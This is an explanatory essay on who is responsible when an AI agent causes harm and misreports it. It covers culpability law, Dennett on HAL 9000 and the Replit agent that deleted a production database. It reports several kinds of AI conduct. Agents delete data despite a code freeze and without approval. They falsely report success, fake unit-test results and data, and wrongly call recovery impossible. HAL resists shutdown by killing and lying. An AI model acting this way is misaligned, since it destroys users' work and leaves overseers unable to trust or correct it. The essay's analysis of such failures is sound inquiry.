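# Responsibility when an AI system causes harm and lies about it

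## Fault, lies and who can be held responsible

Legal systems mostly base responsibility for harm on fault, which means that a person intended the harm, knew it would follow, or took too little care. Fault is harder to assign when the harm involves AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a browser. Agents have destroyed data and damaged computer systems, and some have then given false accounts of what they did. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the system itself can be at fault in such cases, or only the people and companies behind it.

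In an invented example, a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to manage its clients' databases. An employee tells the agent to remove duplicate entries from a veterinary practice's customer records. The agent runs a command that deletes all 9,000 records, then writes, "Duplicates removed, all other records intact." The employee closes the job. Ten days later, a vet looks for a file and finds an empty table. The firm keeps backups for only seven days, so the last good one is gone.

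The developer is the company that built the AI system. The deployer is the bookkeeping firm that put it to use, and the user is the employee who typed the instruction. The transcript is the stored record of the agent's instructions, writing and actions. The agent's closing message is a false report, meaning an untrue account of what happened, whatever the reason for it. Calling the message a lie would require knowing more about why the agent gave that account.

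### The act and the state of mind

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that a prosecutor normally has to prove a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a culpable state of mind (*mens rea*). American lawyers usually define both using the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five states whose culpability rules show its influence.

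The requirement of an act is already a problem for software. The Code defines an act as a "bodily movement", and guilt requires a voluntary act or a failure to do something the person was able to do. Reflexes, sleepwalking and conduct under hypnosis don't count as voluntary. The Code's "person" can be a human being, a corporation or an unincorporated association. Because a machine is none of these, the agent could not be guilty under the Code as it stands, even if it had the required state of mind. Whether a machine can have such a state of mind is a separate dispute. The Code's four levels of culpability are easier to explain with a human clerk in the agent's place.

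| Level | What the Code requires as to the result | The clerk who deletes the records |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | She wants the records gone, perhaps from a grudge against the practice |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | She only wants to free disk space, but knows that the command will empty the table |
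| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She reads a warning that the command may remove everything, and runs it without checking |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | She clicks the warning away unread |

The deletion and the loss are the same in every row. Recklessness differs from negligence only in that the person is aware of the risk. This matters in practice because, where a statute names no level, the Code's default is that prosecutors must show recklessness or worse, so the clerk who never read the warning would go free. Both levels also require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so an ordinary slip at the end of a long week is not a crime.

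If the clerk thought she was working on a test copy, she did not destroy live records purposely or knowingly, though a prosecutor could still call her reckless or negligent for not making sure. Under the Code, being aware of a high probability that the records were live would normally count as knowing it, but not if she actually believed they weren't. For minor offences, and for some created by other statutes, the Code requires no proof of any state of mind, which lawyers call strict liability.

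A claim for compensation needs less than a prosecution. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes the usual test of negligence in American civil cases, which is whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution that the defendant neglected. The reasonable person is more careful than the average person, who sometimes texts while driving. A reasonable clerk would probably have copied the table before a bulk deletion. The veterinary practice could then recover its loss from her employer under vicarious liability, which makes a firm responsible for what its staff do wrong in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong.

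Countries whose law descends from Roman law, among them Germany, France and most of Latin America, divide fault up differently. They use *culpa* for fault in general and also, more narrowly, for carelessness, as opposed to *dolus*, which is intent. *Dolus* covers both a clerk who wants to destroy records and one who knows that her actions will destroy them. A clerk who reads a warning that records could be lost and carries on is harder to classify. German criminal lawyers look at her attitude to the risk. If she accepted the possible loss, she acted with *dolus eventualis*, the weakest form of intent; if she trusted that it wouldn't happen, she was consciously negligent. An American court could call her reckless in either case. Such attitudes are harder to prove than awareness, even in people, and more so in software. The distinction matters less for compensation, because under the German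 Civil Code both intent and negligence give rise to damages. It still matters in contracts, where nobody can exclude liability for their own intent in advance.

### Lies, mistakes and inventions

Suppose the clerk wrote the message "all other records intact". If she had seen the empty table and wanted to keep her employer from finding out, she lied, because she said something she believed was false in order to deceive. If she had looked at the wrong database and seen thousands of healthy records there, she made an honest mistake. But perhaps she never looked, and wrote the sentence because jobs like this one end with a sentence like that, with no view on whether it was true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this kind of talk in *On Bullshit*. Liars have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas the people Frankfurt had in mind do not care whether what they say is true.

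Engineers call a language model's fluent inventions "hallucinations", which can mislead. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* that words such as "learn", "memorize" and "hallucinate" have technical meanings in machine learning that bear little resemblance to what goes on in a human being, and the same caution applies to "lie".

The difference between lying and making something up matters most when somebody wants to blame or punish, and private law often does without it. In *Derry v Peek* (1889) the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it is true, or does not care whether it is true. Under that test, the clerk who never looked is treated much like the liar. In contract cases the speaker's private thoughts may not matter at all. Rane observes that American courts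 ask how a reasonable listener would have understood the words. A Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for information that its chatbot had made up.

To tell whether the agent lied, made a simple mistake or invented its answer, an investigator would start with the order of events in the transcript. If the database returned a count of zero before the agent wrote its message, a simple mistake is hard to believe. If no count ever reached the agent, it had nothing to conceal, and invention is more likely. Many models also produce a chain of thought, text in which the model reasons before it acts. A passage there about keeping the loss from the user would be strong evidence of deception. The absence of such a passage would be weak evidence against deception, because the chain of thought may not reflect everything that drives the model's behaviour. If the agent also filled the empty table with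 made-up customers, or wrote a truthful note in an internal log while sending the user a false message, a lie would be a far better explanation than a mistake.

Investigators can test an AI agent in a way no court can test a human witness, by restoring the situation and rerunning it with one fact changed. If the false report was an honest mistake, it should disappear when the agent is shown the true count. If the agent reports success whatever the table holds, even when nothing depends on the answer, the better explanation is that it made the report up. If it reports accurately when failure has no consequences, but falsely when its instructions threaten to cancel the project over any lost data, the falsehood follows the incentive, as a lie would. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of intention and deception for experiments of this kind. Because a model may respond differently to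 the same input, as Just Security notes, one rerun proves little. Many reruns can show how often the agent reports falsely, but that rate is only indirect evidence about what happened that Friday.

Prosecutors of human defendants also routinely prove states of mind indirectly, from circumstances or by showing that a defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts. Proving an AI agent's state of mind is harder because people infer each other's motives by assuming that other minds are much like their own, and that assumption is disputed for software.

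### What a lie does after the harm

Lying after the event can be a separate crime. In the United States, knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement to the federal government is a federal offence, and in England a person who lies to mislead the police may be guilty of perverting the course of justice. Lies to a private customer are criminal less often. England's Fraud Act 2006 applies only if the speaker is dishonest and intends to cause a gain or a loss. However, she need only know that her statement might be untrue, so a made-up claim can qualify.

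In the example, the false report did most of its damage through delay. On Friday evening the firm could have restored the records from a backup in perhaps an hour, but ten days later nobody could. Because the message turned a recoverable deletion into a permanent loss, a party who could have prevented only the message might still owe compensation for nearly all of the harm. A convincing report of success also postpones the legal deadline for reporting a loss of personal data, because European data protection law normally requires an organisation to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the loss.

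A lie can also serve as evidence that the person who told it is guilty of the original harm. English judges have been wary of this, and the leading authority is a drugs case. Prosecutors had charged Iyabode Ruth Lucas over 25 kilograms of cannabis brought in through Gatwick airport in December 1978. An accomplice gave evidence against her, and the trial judge's summing-up suggested that the jury could find support for his story in her own lies from the witness box. The Court of Appeal, in *R v Lucas (Ruth)* (1981), held that this was wrong and allowed her appeal on that charge, while her conviction over a second importation stood. The Court of Appeal's *Murray v R* (2016) quotes the four conditions that came out of the case:

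1. The lie must be deliberate.
2. It must relate to a material issue.
3. Its motive must be a realisation of guilt and a fear of the truth. Jurors should remember that people also lie to bolster a just cause, out of shame, or to hide disgraceful behaviour from their families.
4. Evidence other than the accomplice's must clearly show that the statement was a lie, for instance an admission or the word of an independent witness.

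In 1994 Parliament abolished the last of the special rules on accomplices, which were the original context for the fourth condition. The other three conditions survived. In *Asad Bhatti v R* (2025), an appeal by a man who had falsely told police that he had never made explosives, the Court of Appeal gave the test in three parts: a deliberate lie, a material issue and a guilty motive. The judges explained that the test is meant to stop jurors from reasoning that a defendant who lied must be guilty. Under *Murray*, the prosecution must still prove the lie beyond reasonable doubt unless the defendant admits it, and the jury must be sure that there was no innocent reason for it.

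If the agent were treated as a defendant, two of the *Lucas* conditions would be easy to meet. Whether the records survived is a material issue, and the server's logs are independent evidence that the message was false. Proving that the falsehood was deliberate is harder, because it requires ruling out mistake and invention. Proving the motive is harder still. A clerk who hides a deletion fears for her job, but an agent might report success because its training rewarded reports that users liked. The message would then have the same cause whether the agent had done something wrong or merely something disappointing. That looks like an innocent reason in the *Lucas* sense, or at least something other than a realisation of guilt.

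Even a proven lie would show only that the agent registered the loss afterwards, not what state it was in when it ran the command. In the English case of *Richens*, a defendant had concealed a killing and lied about it, and the appeal judges thought his lies could not indicate whether he was guilty of murder or manslaughter. The Court of Appeal in *Bhatti* doubted whether all of that reasoning carries over to modern trials, but the logic suits this example well, because a clerk has reason to cover up a careless deletion as well as a malicious one.

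The *Lucas* conditions concern lies told by the accused, and under present law the accused would be a person or a company. The agent's false statement does not automatically count as a lie by the bookkeeping firm. A jury could hardly hold the message against the firm's managers unless one of them knew it was false and let it stand.

### Who might answer

The developer might be responsible for the veterinary practice's loss because it sold a system that reports success without checking. The deployer might be responsible because it gave the agent power to delete and chose to keep backups for only a week. The user might be responsible for giving a loose instruction and closing the job without opening the table. Each of these roles can involve many people. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) imagines a fatal accident with a self-driving vehicle and lists software engineers, testers, compliance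 officers, interface designers and users among those who played a part.

Criminal charges against the makers of a technology seldom succeed. Just Security compares three American cases. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and three people died. They argued that executives knew of the flaw, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. In the third case, Marjorie Knoller kept walking two powerful dogs unmuzzled through her apartment building after repeated warnings and about thirty incidents. When the dogs killed a neighbour, a jury convicted her on every count, including murder, although the murder verdict led to a long dispute on appeal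 over how much she had to know. The cases differ in how specific the warnings were and what the defendant did about them. A bookkeeping firm whose AI agent had already wiped two clients' databases would be in a position much more like Knoller's than Ford's.

Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), by a group of linguists, computer scientists, psychologists, a philosopher and a judge, suggested that society may sometimes want to hold artificial agents themselves responsible, once each has adapted so much to its user that nobody can trace its conduct to design or to experience. It compared such agents to corporations and dangerous animals, and suggested that owners might have to buy insurance before letting an agent speak in public. It also mentioned vicarious liability as a possible precedent, but the fit is imperfect because an employer is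 normally liable in this way only if the employee has committed a wrong. If software cannot commit one, the firm has nothing to be vicariously liable for.

Andreas Matthias named the worry that nobody may be answerable in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose how to act on them. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator answers for the results if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it does not. This arrangement fails for learning machines, because their behaviour comes from training and experience, so no programmer wrote it and no manual can list it. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th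 floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, no person has enough control to be blamed fairly. He added that the creator of an autonomous agent may not learn of a fault until much later. A false report of success makes this delay longer.

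Many philosophers reject the conclusion. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new technology. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) rejects the conclusion in more detail by disputing the premise about control. If a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist, the driver has no control over the car at that moment. We still hold the driver responsible, because someone who knows of the risk and decides to drive has accepted it. Similarly, people who deploy an autonomous system cannot predict when it will go wrong, but they know, or ought to know, the kinds of accident it can cause. Kiener goes further and finds too many responsible people rather than too few. He argues that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against owes the victim an explanation, even if they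 took every care, but they do not necessarily deserve blame or have to pay compensation.

The epilepsy argument seems only to narrow the gap, and its proponents concede that one may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Little of the gap remains in the example, because anyone who gives an agent power to delete records can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones, and each publicised case of an agent misreporting its work makes the false message easier to foresee too. A gap is more likely when the harm is of a kind no one had thought of. Even then, the victim can still be compensated if legislators impose strict liability on a developer or deployer who was not at fault. But punishment usually requires a guilty mind, and perhaps none of the people involved had one.

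Some writers would attribute fault to the AI system itself, and not to the people or companies behind it. This is called direct attribution, and the case for it depends on three questions. The first is whether it is warranted, given what anyone can find out about the system's state when it acted and when it reported. The second is whether it is useful, meaning that it would deter, compensate or explain something that existing rules do not. The third is what it would change for the vets with the empty table and for the firms that would otherwise have to pay them.

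## HAL 9000: could a machine have a guilty mind?

It is easiest to discuss whether software can be at fault at all when we know what the machine was thinking. The best-known such machine is HAL 9000, the fictional computer that runs the spaceship Discovery in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and in the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside it. HAL kills four people and makes false statements to the crew. Readers of the novel also learn what HAL was thinking, which they could not reliably learn about a real agent from its transcript.

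### What HAL does and says

Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake on the film's voyage to Jupiter while three more hibernate. Filmsite's *2001*, a walkthrough of the film with its dialogue, quotes HAL assuring a television interviewer that no computer of its series "has ever made a mistake or distorted information". HAL then reports that the AE-35 unit, part of the antenna that links the ship with Earth, will fail within 72 hours. Bowman brings the unit in and finds nothing wrong with it. Mission Control adds that a twin computer on Earth disagrees with HAL. HAL blames the discrepancy on "human error" and recommends reinstalling the unit and letting it fail.

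The film leaves open whether the fault report is a lie or a mistake. The astronauts discuss this in a sealed pod, where they think HAL cannot hear them. Bowman takes HAL's proposal to test the unit as a sign of integrity, because the test would expose a wrong prediction. Poole replies that this is true only "if he knew he was wrong". The test would also send an astronaut outside and temporarily cut contact with Earth, which would suit a machine with a plan. They agree that they will have to disconnect HAL's higher functions if the unit does not fail, but HAL is reading their lips through the window.

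When Poole goes out to reinstall the unit, HAL uses Poole's pod to cut off his air. Bowman asks whether HAL knows what happened, and HAL answers, "I'm sorry, Dave. I don't have enough information." Bowman takes another pod to recover the body. While he is out, HAL shuts down the three sleepers' life support and then refuses to let him back in. Bowman enters through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules one by one. A recorded briefing then plays, revealing that the mission is to follow up a signal from an alien object found on the Moon, and that HAL had known this all along.

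The study guide Shmoop counts the answer about Poole as HAL's first outright lie to a human being, but an earlier remark is also a candidate. Before the fault report, HAL asked Bowman about rumours of something dug up on the Moon and said, "I never gave these stories much credence," although it knew they were true. HAL may have been testing Bowman's morale, since it agreed when he asked whether this was for a psychology report, but the statement was still false.

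Clarke and Kubrick explained HAL's breakdown differently. In Clarke's novel, HAL's makers built it to report accurately, but its orders required it to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. This conflict caused its errors, and if the crew died, it would have nobody left to deceive. In the 1984 film sequel, HAL's designer complains that people "who find it easy to lie" ordered HAL to lie when it did not know how. Kubrick told Joseph Gelmis, in *The Film Director as Superstar*, that HAL had an emotional crisis because it "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". In Clarke's version, much of the blame belongs to the officials who gave the contradictory orders, whereas in Kubrick's the trouble starts with HAL's reaction to its own error.

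### Dennett's argument

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1997), in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*, asked whether a machine like this could be guilty of murder. The MIT Press republished the essay in 2020 as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*

Dennett begins with the legal concept of a guilty mind, quoting a dictionary of philosophy that sorts culpable states of mind into purpose, belief and negligence. He points out that none of these requires the killer to feel anything. Courts do not treat a murderer more leniently for being cold-blooded. Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, would meet the legal requirement too.

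Dennett then argues that some computers already have purposes and beliefs, if only in rudimentary form. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. While its king was under heavy attack, Deep Blue used a move to take a stray pawn because it had calculated that it had time, which human grandmasters would not have dared to do. Dennett calls Deep Blue an intentional system, meaning that people can predict and explain its behavior by attributing to it beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. He also thinks it deserves the credit for the win, because its designers did not find the winning moves, just as Kasparov's teachers did not win his games for him.

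Even if Deep Blue deserves credit for a chess game, it had no opportunity to do wrong, because its whole world was a chessboard and cheating was "literally unthinkable" to it. Dennett also holds that moral responsibility requires higher-order intentionality, the capacity to have beliefs about beliefs and desires about desires. Deep Blue monitored itself a little, in that it never searched the same line of play twice, but this was a fixed feature of its design. It could not notice a bad habit in its own play, criticise it and change it. A machine that could do so would be teachable. Dennett's premise is most plausible here, because blaming someone makes most sense if they can look at what they did and revise the aims behind it. The essay asserts the premise more than it argues for it. The 1996 draft of *Did HAL Commit Murder?* refers readers to Dennett's earlier paper "Conditions of Personhood",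 where the relevant beliefs and desires can be about other people's minds as well as one's own.

HAL seems to meet the condition. When the antenna unit turns out to be sound, HAL remarks that it has never seen anything quite like this, so it has noticed that the situation is new to it. It also mentions suspicions that it cannot put out of its mind. Dennett takes this as a sincere report of an intrusive thought, though HAL was talking about rumours it knew to be true. As Bowman is on his way to disconnect it, HAL professes "the greatest enthusiasm and confidence in the mission". Dennett cannot say whether HAL means it. He argues that a being can mean such a sentence only if it could also say it without meaning it, and that a higher-order mind brings the opportunity to deceive oneself or others.

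The last step is to show that such a machine is possible. Dennett listed seven ways HAL might have come about, from a man hidden behind the console to a computer whose programmers typed in everything it knows. The man would be too slow, and the typing would take hundreds of person-centuries. Dennett expected the practical route to be years of learning in a body, and he bet on Cog, a humanoid robot that a team at MIT was then building. But he insisted that the body was only a convenience. Engineers could copy the finished system by the thousand, and a machine with an invented past but the same abilities would have the same moral standing. The purpose of a humanlike past would be to give HAL knowledge of the world and "a modicum of understanding or empathy about the human condition". A modicum is enough, since we hold many people responsible who have little understanding or empathy.

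The bet on Cog failed. Language models acquired broad knowledge of human life from text, without a childhood or a body. That removes Dennett's main practical obstacle, but leaves open whether a system trained this way also has the modicum of understanding.

### The excuses HAL might plead

Dennett argues that a machine could be guilty, but he never gives a verdict on HAL. He considers the grounds on which courts excuse people and finds that HAL might qualify for several.

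HAL might have been insane. If its design included something like emotions, which redirected its attention and changed its priorities, the strain of the mission or a blown fuse could have disrupted it. Dennett thinks proof of such a breakdown should reduce HAL's responsibility just as it does a human's. HAL might also have been brainwashed, since its makers trained it for this mission. Dennett asks whether the trained agent can still think for itself, meaning whether new evidence and good arguments can still change its mind. The only sign that HAL could not is its mistaken fault report, and he gives this little weight because a computer that takes shortcuts to think quickly must sometimes go wrong, whatever its makers claim.

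Dennett spends longer on duress, which he takes to include killing in self-defence. If he were HAL's lawyer, he would argue that disconnecting HAL was assault but not attempted murder, because Bowman removed the memory modules without smashing them. But HAL may not have known that it could be switched on again. In the novel it expects "an unimaginable state of unconsciousness", and its trainers might be to blame for not telling it more. HAL may also have believed that its disconnection would doom the mission. Dennett asks what we would do in its place if we thought the mission more important than anything else.

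This is good advocacy, but the defences fit some of the killings better than others. The sleeping crew members had threatened nobody, so self-defence cannot explain their deaths. English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder. That leaves insanity and the belief about the mission. HAL's false answer about Poole counts somewhat against insanity, because a machine that hides what it has done is still keeping track of events and the people around it.

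Nobody stands trial in the film. Bowman disconnects HAL, but he and Poole had agreed before anyone died that a malfunction would be reason enough to do that. A guilty verdict would not have changed the decision. It might have changed how an inquiry on Earth treated the officials who had ordered HAL to keep the secret, and those officials would have had an obvious interest in that verdict.

### What the lie adds

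Dennett mentions that higher-order minds can deceive others but does not explain how deception works. A false statement alone is not enough, since even a stopped clock can give the wrong time. During a chess game with Poole, HAL announces a winning move as "Queen to Bishop Three" when, as Filmsite points out, it should have said six. Poole accepts the move and resigns, but nothing suggests that HAL's false statement was more than a slip.

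To deceive Bowman about Poole's death, HAL must in some sense represent what Bowman believes, what he would believe after hearing HAL's answer, and what he would do if he learned the truth. HAL wants Bowman to believe that HAL does not know what happened. This is a desire about a belief about knowledge, which makes it a clear case of the higher-order states that Dennett requires.

HAL also changes its story according to what Bowman knows. While Bowman is still on board and may suspect nothing, HAL claims ignorance. Once he is locked outside without his helmet, it stops pretending. In the dialogue reproduced by the University of Illinois, Bowman asks what the problem is, and HAL replies, "I think you know what the problem is just as well as I do." Bowman then lies too, claiming not to know what HAL is talking about. HAL answers that it knows of the plan to disconnect it, and that the precautions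 in the pod failed because it could see the astronauts' lips move. A stock phrase that the computer produced after every accident would not change with what the listener knew.

All this may show a guilty mind, or only that talk of beliefs and desires is a convenient way to describe HAL. Dennett sees little difference between the two, because he thinks a system has beliefs if people can predict it richly and reliably by attributing beliefs to it. But simple mechanisms can sometimes fit the same description. Some birds drag a wing as if it were broken when a fox comes near the nest. It is useful to say that the bird wants the fox to think it is injured, but an inherited routine might produce the same behaviour. A performance that changes with what the audience knows would be evidence against such a routine. HAL's performance does change in this way, and Clarke's narration removes most of the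 remaining doubt.

A court would give this kind of evidence a lot of weight. If HAL's plans depended on the fact that Poole would die without air, and HAL then hid that fact from the one person who could act on it, it would be perverse to deny that HAL knew it. The lip-reading is evidence that HAL had a motive before the killing, which a later lie could not show on its own. But the lie is not evidence that HAL thought the killing was wrong. HAL may have lied only because it expected Bowman to interfere if he knew, just as a chess player hides a plan so that the opponent won't block it.

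### Feeling and moral reasons

In *Moral zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that no system can be responsible for anything unless it is sentient, which she takes to mean that it can at least feel pleasure and pain. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz argues that the idea of such a creature being a moral agent is incoherent.

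Véliz argues that to be responsible, one must be able to act for moral reasons. Such reasons must matter to the agent, and things can matter only to a being that feels. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps back, but if it has never felt pain, it is doubtful that the woman's pain was its reason for moving. Similarly, a machine's "values" would be items on a list with numbers attached. Véliz draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally and that some sentiment must.

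Dennett's examples of Spock and the cold-blooded murderer show that a guilty mind does not need remorse. But both can feel pain, so they do not refute Véliz's view that a guilty mind needs sentience. HAL does not help Dennett much either, because Clarke tells his readers that HAL is conscious. In the film, Bowman is more careful and doubts that anyone can truthfully say whether HAL has real feelings. Véliz admits that she cannot prove that software feels nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks. She places the burden of proof on those who think software does feel, which seems reasonable for present AI systems.

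The weaker link in Véliz's argument is between having felt pain and understanding harm. She allows that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, so the experience need not match. Many wrongs are also not directly painful. An agent that had never suffered could work out in detail how losing customer records harms a practice. Véliz could reply that the loss matters only because it makes people's lives worse, and that a machine could list every consequence without seeing why any of them is bad. The central question is whether an agent that fully grasped the consequences would still be missing something, and no behavioural test seems able to settle it.

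Véliz's second objection, which does not depend on pain, uses the example of a robot that offers to carry a stranger's shopping. She argues that the stranger's tired arms are not a reason for the robot, because they only trigger an instruction. Nobody can persuade an algorithm, in her view, only programme it. This no longer describes the behaviour of agents built on language models, which change course when a user gives them an argument and sometimes refuse a task on moral grounds. Her deeper point survives, because she can compare these agents to psychopaths, who can talk fluently about moral arguments and report what other people consider wrong, yet feel no moral conviction. She agrees with philosophers who deny that psychopaths are full moral agents. Robert Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, likewise holds that attempts to build ethics into machines misunderstand what ethics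 is.

On this objection, HAL's lie need not show that it is a responsible agent. The better HAL predicts Bowman's moral reactions, the better it can deceive him, but it could predict them without giving them any weight. The objectors think a responsible agent must be answerable to others, which means recognising their claims and accepting that it owes them a justification. HAL does offer a justification when it tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. This has at least the outward form of answering for its actions, although the film never shows whether a better argument would have changed what HAL did.

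### Companies and the functional view

Defenders of machine responsibility usually reply that a state is a belief because of what it does, such as recording how things are and guiding action, not because of what it is made of or how it feels. Véliz answers that software may never match human moral judgment, because it follows stand-ins for moral reasons. Software told never to make people cry, for example, will make the wrong decision about a child who needs a vaccination. The example fits software that follows written rules better than software that learns from examples, although the second kind can also learn to follow a stand-in. Her more important worry is that if people blame the algorithm, those who designed and deployed it may escape blame and take less care next time. This is a serious argument against blaming machines, but it would apply even if they deserved blame.

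Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we already treat some things without human minds of their own as agents. He counts an entity as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on the two together. Firms and nation states can meet these conditions. Economists explain what a firm does by its goals and information, and no other explanation works as well. List argues that if a property is indispensable to our best explanation of something, we may provisionally assume that the thing really has it. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street are not an agent, because ascribing a goal to them as a group doesn't help us understand what they do.

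AI systems can meet the same three conditions. List does not infer from this that they can be blamed, because moral agency demands more than intentional agency. He tentatively suggests that an AI system, like a company, might qualify as a responsible moral agent under certain conditions. He had argued in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that some organised groups bear a responsibility that does not reduce to that of their members, and that this supports holding companies criminally liable. For AI, he proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them function as moral agents, or if someone has agreed to take on the liability. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and that there are other ways to check a system's quality.

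Comparing HAL to a company is awkward for anyone who thinks that responsibility requires sentience and also that companies can be guilty. A company feels no pain, yet many legal systems convict companies. The obvious reply is that a company contains people who do feel, and who can recognise a moral objection in a board meeting and change the company's course, whereas HAL contains nobody. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the law can do without a sentient defendant than that responsibility can exist where no sentient being is involved. It can also be used to argue that companies are not responsible either, since List mentions two philosophers, Hakli and Mäkelä, who treat robots and collectives alike and conclude that neither can be morally responsible.

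Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor apply the functional view to criminal law in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2020). They claim that an AI system can have the attitudes relevant to mens rea, and they treat the cognitive capacities needed for responsibility as a further requirement. This fits how courts infer a defendant's knowledge from the circumstances, without asking whether the right inner experience came with it. Courts haven't had to ask, because every human defendant is sentient, so it is hard to say whether the law treats experience as irrelevant or takes it for granted.

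### Knowing and deserving blame

Whether HAL meets a legal test of knowledge or intent is a separate question from whether it deserves blame. The law already separates the two for human beings. A nine-year-old in England who pushes another child into a canal may know that the child cannot swim, and may want him to drown, but no court can convict her because English law sets the age of criminal responsibility at ten. Conversely, if Véliz is right, psychopaths are not fully responsible for what they do, yet courts regularly convict them, and the *Model Penal Code* denies the insanity defence to people whose only abnormality is repeated criminal or antisocial conduct.

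Stuart and Kneer (2021) note in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that philosophers tend to find it absurd to blame a robot, but experiments suggest that other people blame robots in some contexts. Such findings may help predict how a jury would react to a lying machine, but they cannot show that the machine deserves blame.

The evidence against HAL mainly concerns whether it knew what it was doing and meant to do it. HAL read the astronauts' lips, cut off Poole's air and told Bowman that it did not have enough information. Someone who accepts the functional view can conclude from this that HAL acted knowingly and intentionally. To conclude that HAL deserves blame, they would also have to believe that Poole's death could matter to it as more than the removal of an obstacle.

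## Coding agents that deleted data: a false report and later confessions

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from instructions in plain English. Unlike readers of Clarke's novel, who are told what HAL was thinking, Lemkin had only the agent's messages and whatever he could check for himself.

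### The Replit deletion

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts day by day. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, although he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days. On 18 July he wrote that it "was lying and being deceptive all day". He said it had hidden bugs behind fake data and fake reports and had lied about a unit test, an automatic check that one part of a program works. Then he found that the agent had deleted his production database, which held his real records, despite a code freeze that barred it from changing anything without his permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

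Lemkin complained that the agent "hid and lied about it". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes posts in which he says he caught it when a batch job failed and he pushed for an explanation. According to Fortune, the agent then admitted running unauthorised commands and ignoring an instruction to wait for human approval, and said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. It told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version because it had destroyed them all. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked.

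Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". He offered Lemkin a refund (SFist, 2025). Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. These changes addressed a weakness, because the freeze had been only an instruction to the agent, which nothing in the software enforced. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and said that the agent broke it within seconds.

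Masad's post establishes that the deletion happened. The rollback succeeded, so the agent was wrong to call it impossible. The details of the freeze and the instructions come mainly from Lemkin, and the claim that the agent panicked comes only from the agent itself.

### Lie, error or invention

The agent's statement about the rollback is the easiest to assess. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as reversing "any database changes", so the correct answer was available. But it is hard to see what the agent could have gained by deceiving Lemkin, because telling a customer that his data is gone for ever makes the deletion look worse. An error or an invention is therefore more likely than a lie, and Lemkin allowed for both. If he had believed the message and given up on his data, it would have mattered little whether the agent meant to deceive him, and Replit would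 have had to explain why its agent contradicted its own guide.

The unit test report is more suspicious. The agent may have seen a failure and reported a pass, or never run the test and invented the result. It may also have rewritten the test so the program would pass, which would make its report literally true but misleading. Lemkin's complaint that it "lied again in our unit tests" fits all three possibilities, and only a log of what ran and what it returned could show which happened.

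Lemkin also described a database of 4,000 fictional people. The agent doesn't seem to have created them to cover up the deletion, because Lemkin was complaining about fake data before he reported the deletion, and The Register lists the fictional people among the agent's other errors. Programmers often fill a table with dummy records to test a program. Lemkin said he had told the agent eleven times, in capitals, not to do this, so by his account it disobeyed him. Whether it also deceived him depends on whether it presented the people as real.

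Only part of the panic story can be checked. A server log would show whether the queries came back empty before the deletion, but no log could show that the agent panicked. Empty results could help the agent's defence, because if it took them to mean that the database held nothing, it was in the same position as the clerk who thinks she is working on a test copy.

Lemkin later told Fortune that all AIs "lie" and that he should have challenged what the agent told him. Challenging the agent is sensible, but it leaves the customer to do the checking. Establishing that the agent had lied would probably not have changed the outcome for him, since Masad had already treated the failure as Replit's and the data had been restored.

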